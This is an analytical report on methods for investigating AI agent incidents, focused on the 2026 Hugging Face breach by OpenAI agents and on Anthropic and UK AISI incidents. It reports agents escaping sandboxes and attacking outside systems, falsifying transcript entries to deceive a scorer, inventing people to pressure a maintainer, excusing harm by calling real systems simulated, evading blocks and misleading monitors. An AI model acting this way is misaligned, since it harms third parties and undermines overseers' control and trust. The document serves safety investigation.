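The but-for test can rule out a factor that was capable of causing the failure on its own. Suppose the refund agent's prompt contains two sentences, "Make sure every customer leaves happy" and "Never let a complaint escalate", and either is enough to produce refunds in 18% of runs. Deleting either one leaves the rate at 18% because the other is still there, so an investigator who deletes one sentence at a time would wrongly rule out both. Deleting them together would lower the rate to 2%.

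Testing combinations of sentences would remedy this, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten sentences have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 100 times takes more than 100,000 runs.

Aditya and Gerson describe a milder form of the problem in *Why did my model do that*. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding pitch for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning for the investors. Removing the ethically troubling details cut this to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit, and only a combination of edits brought it down to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after other edits had removed stronger reasons for a warning, so an investigator who tested that change alone would have wrongly ruled out the country as a cause.

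When a failure needs two mistakes, the but-for test goes wrong in the other direction and gives each one the full blame. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over the possible combinations. In one simulated example, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled:

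- If the software resamples both steps, the run fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).
- If it keeps one mistake and resamples the other step, the run fails 30% of the time.
- If it keeps both mistakes, the run always fails.

The first mistake therefore adds 21 percentage points when the second step is left to chance and 70 when the second step has already gone wrong, for an average of 45.5. The second mistake also averages 45.5 points, so together they account for the full rise from 9% to 100%. The software estimated 44 and 45 points. An even split divides responsibility fairly, but it doesn't help a developer decide which step would be easier to fix.

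The same edit can have opposite effects in different situations. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* tested seven models on tasks where they could falsify a record. Stressing the goal raised the falsification rate from 37.5% to 45.3% for medical claims, but lowered it from 88.7% to 81.5% for album sales. So a cause found in one incident may not have the same effect in another.

### Edits that create a new situation

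An edit can change more than the investigator intended. Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and may leave a later "this" with nothing to refer to. As a precaution, the investigator can replace the sentence with neutral text of the same length.

Editing a model's reasoning is harder still. In the blackmail and whistleblowing tests in *Thought Branches*, Macar found that handwritten replacement sentences barely changed the results. Sentences the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. The handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. So if an investigator rewrites a line of reasoning by hand and nothing changes, the original line may still have affected the outcome.

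The apparent source of a statement can affect a model's response as much as the wording does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that took a false claim from the model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An investigator who pastes an agent's earlier reasoning into the user's message may therefore get a much more critical agent than the one that failed.

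Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn against editing the agent's log without restoring its environment to match. If the investigator removes the agent's mistaken delete command from its history but leaves the folder missing, the agent faces a missing folder with no record of why it is gone. Its response would reveal little about what it would have done if it had never made the mistake. To find that out, the investigator has to start the rerun before the deletion, with the folder intact.

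### Causes outside the log

Some causes lie in the model's training, and no edit to the input can remove them. The UK's AI Security Institute edited the log of a real incident and resumed the run from there, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued its unauthorised attack even with 16 edits in place. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but their evidence is indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

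The but-for test still works on training if someone can repeat the training. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* investigated a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2, an open model family, picked up while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 2's developers had released versions from before and after that stage, so Goodfire could see when the behaviour began. Goodfire then ranked the training pairs by how likely they seemed to have caused it, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, repeated the stage and measured the harmful responses again. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, and even its provider may be unwilling to pay to retrain a very large one.

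Reruns reveal even less about decisions inside a company. xAI could use them to find out which lines made Grok offensive, but not why outdated instructions were still in its code or who had approved the update. To answer those questions, investigators would need code reviews, staff messages and interviews.

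## What was learned about the Hugging Face breach without rerunning the main model?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had the agents' written reasoning, which is more than any cockpit recorder captures. But they couldn't run the model behind most of the activity, so they had to work from records, much as crash investigators do.

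OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task requires an agent to use one particular weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Starting on July 8, agents set up a shared message board and used security flaws to reach the internet, and by July 13 they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, all without any human telling them to.

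Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials when OpenAI asked it to. The matching credentials linked the two companies' records, much as the moment of impact had linked the two flight recorders in the Washington collision.

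### Three investigations

Hugging Face could see what the intruders did but not what they were thinking. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. It covers about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

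The log was much less informative about who was acting. In a passage skybrian quoted from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company still attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent". People with access to OpenAI's transcripts later counted about 700 agents.

OpenAI had the most evidence. For its August 26 technical report, it examined its own systems, the agents' transcripts and the training of the models involved, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike.

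On the same day, two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the only outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
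|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 17,600 recovered actions | System logs, transcripts and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time | Two weeks from the end of the intrusion to the timeline | Just over five weeks from the alert to the report | Six days on site between July 29 and August 16 |
| Access | Its own systems, but not the agents' reasoning | Its own systems and records | Data supplied by OpenAI, but not the main model |
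| Main contribution | What the intruders did and what they reached | How the agents got out and what training may have taught them | How the agents reasoned and worked together |

These accounts and a software supplier's disclosure agree on the main events, but some of them draw on others. OpenAI used the outside investigation in its own analysis, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. "Independent" is therefore too strong a word for the four accounts, although Breached.company, a security blog, uses it and says they corroborate each other. The best independent check is Hugging Face's early work, because the company had reconstructed much of the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

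### Only 30% of the activity

The outside investigators nearly published a much poorer account because the set of transcripts they first received was incomplete. During their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this collection was, they later took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

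OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

The larger collection changed the findings. The investigators learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. A replay would have needed the same check for completeness, because investigators who rerun only the transcripts a company selected could easily study an unrepresentative part of the incident.

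### What were the agents after?

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" that had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents already knew how to work out their flags by cheating. These agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would study their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

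The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

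The agents anticipated a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had already worked out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts this and notes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The technical report published the same day still describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions.

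The transcripts also show that many agents had not misunderstood the rules. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps, such as emailing the owner of a dataset under false pretences. One refused to take part at all. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

This evidence shows only what the agents wrote, and a chain of thought can leave out what drove a decision. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two reasons, but a reader can't tell whether either affected its decision. An investigator with access to the model could test each reason separately by removing the other agents' messages from the input and resampling, then restoring the messages and substituting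 a task the agent could solve.

### How much did the impossible tasks matter?

OpenAI's best evidence about causes came from comparing tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47).

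The gap is far too large to be chance, but it has two plausible explanations. An agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the board the more they reasoned. The comparison can't separate these two effects. Giving solvable and impossible tasks the same time limit would help, but that requires new runs.

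Unsolved tasks are also only a rough stand-in for impossible ones. ExploitGym estimates that the intended weakness can't be used in 30% to 40% of the target programs, yet OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some of those correct answers came from cheating.

The incident had one advantage over an air crash, because hundreds of copies of the same model faced similar situations at the same time. This is weaker evidence than resampling would give, because the copies read each other's messages and had different tasks and different limits on how long they could run. If one persuasive message drew in 200 agents, their decisions weren't independent and show the effect of only one influence.

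OpenAI also examined the main model's training. During one training run, the model increasingly probed its environment for ways around its restrictions, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, for example when an agent obtained a hidden reference program and copied it as its answer. These rewards are a plausible cause of what happened in July, but OpenAI would have to repeat the training without them to show that the agents would then have stayed within bounds.

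### Missing times and false entries

For most transcripts, the investigators knew roughly when the run started and ended but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI told them it couldn't recover the exact times because time and computing power were limited. They needed the times to work out which agent had influenced which, since an agent can't act on a message before another agent posts it.

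They therefore estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it mostly covers stretches with many clock readings close together. The estimates are good enough for a sequence that unfolded over hours, such as the spread of the attack on July 11, but they can't reliably order two events a few seconds apart.

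Most transcripts also had gaps. The agents' temporary computers sometimes reset and wiped recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. The investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large group of agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI model had picked out as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, so they can't say how those agents would have tried to finish their tasks.

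More troubling, agents had made the record of their own actions inaccurate in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They found no sign that agents had rewritten earlier parts of a transcript, though many aimed to. The agents' stated goal was to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

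Crash investigators also work with unreliable records, such as the mislabelled altitude field on the Army helicopter's recorder, but an AI agent might edit its own records to improve its score. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach admit that skilful falsification might leave no trace. They argue that if agents had managed it, there would probably also be signs of attempts better than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery. That is reasonable, though the AI model that searched for signs of falsification missed several that the investigators knew about.

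A false log entry is less of a problem for a replay than for a timeline. According to Wijk and colleagues, the method didn't let agents see any results missing from the transcript. The model therefore read the same false text that is in the log, and an investigator could feed that text back to the model to study its next decision. But the entry would mislead anyone trying to establish what the agent's tools had done.

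OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This seems to conflict with the outside investigators' finding of altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues couldn't raise it before publication because they didn't see OpenAI's report until it came out, although OpenAI had commented on drafts of theirs.

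### A participant reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available. This took about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

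Sol was also a participant in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it.

The investigators found ordinary mistakes in Sol's work. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review this, suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

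Wijk and colleagues never caught Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They judge that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They checked what they could by hand, but Sol had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and much of what they read depended on which excerpts it chose.

The counts and the general sequence of the attack are probably reliable, because the investigators could check many of the counts against the message board, and Hugging Face's own log supports the sequence. Judgements about motive and deception deserve more doubt, because a sympathetic reader would skew those the most. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been a useful check.

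Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own machines. OpenAI could have done this too, without sending its transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI's filters also hindered the outside investigators until it gave them a version of Sol without filters.

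### A model in locked storage

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model. OpenAI told them that after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either.

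OpenAI says it had locked down the model's weights by July 23 and stopped running the model altogether on July 25, four days before the outside investigators arrived. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies its researchers had been using. The weights apparently still exist, so a decision prevents a rerun, whereas after an air crash the obstacle would be that the aircraft was destroyed.

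OpenAI had reason to be cautious, since the model had just escaped from an environment OpenAI had built to contain it. But an investigator can study many of the model's decisions without letting it act. The investigator could load the model on a machine with no network connection, give it an agent's transcript up to just before the agent joined the attack, and record what it writes next. Nobody would need to carry out its commands or rebuild Hugging Face's servers.

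Such a test could have answered the main open questions about motive. It could have shown whether the model would still decide to join the attack if it was told that the scorer checked only the flag, or if it had a simple way to report that a task was impossible. More than 90% of the agents active at the time joined, so a few dozen runs of each version would be enough to detect a large drop in that share.

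Sol was available throughout, but it was trained differently from the withdrawn model, so its answers couldn't substitute for that model's. Wijk and colleagues describe using Sol to read evidence and report no reruns of Sol's own decisions during the attack. OpenAI ran some new experiments after the incident, but the published findings about why these particular agents acted as they did rest almost entirely on records.

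### The questions nobody outside could ask

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test itself. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed such investigations should cover: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the company had handled the incident.

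The NTSB put subjects like those last two at the top of its findings on the Washington collision. OpenAI's own account shows why they matter. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the employees on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders handling that outage didn't know how significant the message board was.

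If OpenAI had halted the tests in June, the July attack would very probably not have happened, and seeing this doesn't require rerunning the model. It remains unclear why the warnings didn't reach the people who could have acted on them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this.

### Criticism and the investigators' defence

OpenAI's early disclosures drew complaints. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calling the July 21 announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry wanted to know, among other things, how the model had rationalised its behaviour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release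 the details for others in the industry to study.

The August reports answered much of this, but outsiders still can't check the analysis. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version has more than 100. The investigators had to paraphrase others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

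Dubach objects more generally, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that the absence of something from the logs under review doesn't prove it didn't happen. He also distrusts explanations based only on the model, because security, tools and permissions all affect what a model can do. The outside investigation is open to both criticisms, though the investigators state the limits of their evidence plainly and OpenAI had ruled most of the surrounding system out of scope.

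Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the free computing. They defend the exercise as an "excellent precedent". They say OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had identified. Without that access, the public would have had to rely solely on OpenAI's account of what the agents were thinking.

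In a footnote, they say that they depend on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. This affected some of their decisions when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission gives readers a reason to trust the report's counts more than its choice of emphasis.

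## What have developers learned by recreating agent incidents?

Anthropic could run the models behind its own incidents, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach couldn't run the main model involved. After OpenAI disclosed that breach, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

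Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the models kept describing the real internet as simulated. Six weeks later, after rerunning the incidents, the company changed its explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. Anthropic also concedes that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

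### Similar attacks, different causes

All the incidents happened in exercises built by one outside company, in which an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a flag. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public collection from which people install most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In another exercise, the test system shut down the target on schedule, and an internal research model broke into a stranger's system while looking for it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

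In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The model tried eight times to give up on an impossible task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the other three.

For the first three incidents, Anthropic edited the logs at chosen points and let the original model continue, while another Claude model simulated the results of any further tool calls. These reruns showed that similar attacks had different causes.

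Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all the runs where the model still acted, it only read data. A message from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, and its mistake was to assume that it had permission.

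Mythos 5 responded differently to stronger evidence that the internet was real. When it saw this evidence just before committing to the PyPI plan, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the stronger evidence. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the original plan, but in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

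Mythos 5 was capable of recognising evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Lack of ability can't easily explain this gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the model knew the truth and concealed it. Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity gave only weak hints of hidden doubt.

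A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start might have had little effect by the end.

In the log, the research model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. An investigator with only the log could easily have thought the model's judgement was much better than it was.

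Anthropic then inserted sentences into the model's reasoning at the same point. The model stopped every time after a statement that the target was real, and continued every time after a statement that the target was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the stopping rate to 14%, so inserting almost any text may have had some effect. Without that comparison, an investigator could attribute the effect of the interruption to the meaning of the inserted words.

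The most practical result came when Anthropic told the research model in its instructions that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. In reruns from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. A working way to quit might have prevented this attack, and perhaps also the one by the early Opus 4.6.

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour in these reruns may have continued an earlier pattern, because the reruns began partway through logs in which the models had often already misbehaved. To test this, the company had to start the reruns from the beginning.

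### Rebuilding the scene

Anthropic built recreations in which an AI auditor simulates the environment by writing the tool results and other people's messages, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model can solve a security exercise only by going outside its stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. In another scenario, the model gets ordinary coding tasks that it can't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in.

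| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures for the security exercise come from 150 runs, and the gap between Mythos 5 and every other model is far too large to be chance. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's chart.

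The recreations differ from the real events in several ways. The original prompts didn't state which systems were in scope, while the recreated exercise did. The auditor was looking for harmful behavior, which probably raised the rates. The biggest difference is that the models in the recreations were right when they treated the situation as fake. They treated at least part of it as fake in every severely harmful run. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

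If a model correctly recognizes that its environment is fake, a harmful action there is weaker evidence of danger than the same action on the real internet. It still matters, because Mythos 5 had also excused its actions by claiming that a real environment was fake.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task and a message board on which other agents had left instructions. None of its eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%.

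The cheating model's result supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewards for cheating during training contributed to the real breach. The other models' zeros are less informative because the tests were probably small. The width of the cheating model's interval implies only about 50 runs, and if the other models had as many, each could still attack up to 6% of the time. A much lower rate could be enough to start an attack among hundreds of agents that read one another's messages.

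### A search through training

Anthropic next tried to find out where the biased reasoning came from. It wrote 12 scenarios meant to provoke such reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2.

But Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, even though they all scored worse on biased reasoning, averaging about 4.5 or more. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, therefore probably doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 stood out.

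If training had rewarded the habit, it should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic searched training records with AI classifiers, which flagged mild cases, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in the main stage of training and 2.0% late in it. In certain computer-use tasks, the model also became less likely to excuse reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated, with the rate falling from 0.65% to 0.14%.

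Anthropic found no single root cause. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A falling rate of detected episodes doesn't rule this out, since the classifiers counted only episodes in which the model also did something wrong.

Anthropic's main hypothesis concerns training that it left out of Mythos 5. It had built early versions of deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers the choice a mistake.

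To test the idea, Anthropic resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is a but-for test applied to training, and the best evidence in the assessment about a cause outside the logs. It shows that more of this training reduces biased reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the retrained model would also have refrained from the PyPI attack. The broader set also isn't the same as the few early tasks Anthropic had left out.

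### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, and already had repeated runs to compare. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models between July 25 and 28, with internet access deliberately enabled. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

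AISI's runs give a rough estimate of how often the same conditions would lead to another incident, which a single accident can't show. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in their 44 runs combined.

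With so few runs, the plausible range is about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol. These ranges are too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Without that credential, Sol's count might have been zero.

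AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which made the task seem unsolvable without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. None of the agents had explicit rules on how they could use the internet.

When Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI recreated the Mythos 5 attack, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Sixteen edits indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved failed to stop the attack. When asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks from every run to three in 25.

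This differs from Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the PyPI plan completely, but the two tests used different incidents, and Anthropic followed the model for only five turns. Mythos 5 had ignored even a recent reminder after a few turns of its own work, so some of the difference may reflect how long each team followed the model.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, did so in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

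Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the worst, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 were 0.3% and 33% respectively. Much of this gap may arise because Anthropic's figure includes faking an identity, while AISI's covers only the last step of an attack. Opus 4.8 faked an identity in 27% of AISI's runs, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Recreations are therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often one will cause harm.

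A low rate of harmful actions doesn't always reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5 didn't take the harmful action, the reason in its chain of thought was usually a practical obstacle rather than the harm, so it might take the action more often in a scenario with fewer obstacles.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so after the incident it tested what its product safeguards would have done. It built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production scaffold and system prompt reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100, compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research models.

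The result would be very useful if it holds up, because a prompt is much easier to change than a model. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it describes the scaffold as ChatGPT's in one passage and as its coding agent Codex's in another. It also gives no failure rates or number of runs, and says only that the rate "can" fall that far. If the model failed in half its runs before the change, OpenAI would need about 600 runs without a failure afterward to be confident of a hundredfold drop. The scaffold and the prompt also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

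OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which another model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, on logged runs from the breach. In each run tested, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls this result preliminary too. Because OpenAI didn't rerun the agents, the test can't show what they would have done after being blocked.

Anthropic tested its own version of such a reviewer, which would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a small number of reruns that continued after a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block with a similar action, and the reviewer stopped it again.

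A separate Anthropic monitor that reads logs afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's repeated claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be right, since the agents in that incident often wrote openly that the attack was out of bounds, but the same monitoring might not work on a model that reasons like Mythos 5.

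### When a model recognises the test

The main threat to any recreation is that the model may detect it and behave differently. If the model treats its targets as fake, it may attack more freely than it would in real use, which makes the measured rate of misbehaviour too high. The rate will be too low if the model behaves unusually well because it detects a test of its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in 2026 by classifying the models' reasoning. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%. This makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, though the attacks went beyond its instructions whether or not the environment was real.

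Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models recognised the purpose much more often and attacked much less. The drop in attacks could come from better alignment or from better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two.

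One response is to build tests from real conversations. A developer cuts off a real log before a decision and has the model under test continue it. The log contains real people's wording, files and mistakes, which an AI auditor has trouble imitating. OpenAI has applied a method it calls deployment simulation to internal Codex traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models stated they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. By this measure, recognition is far rarer than in AISI's invented scenarios. The figure also shows that models sometimes call real surroundings simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

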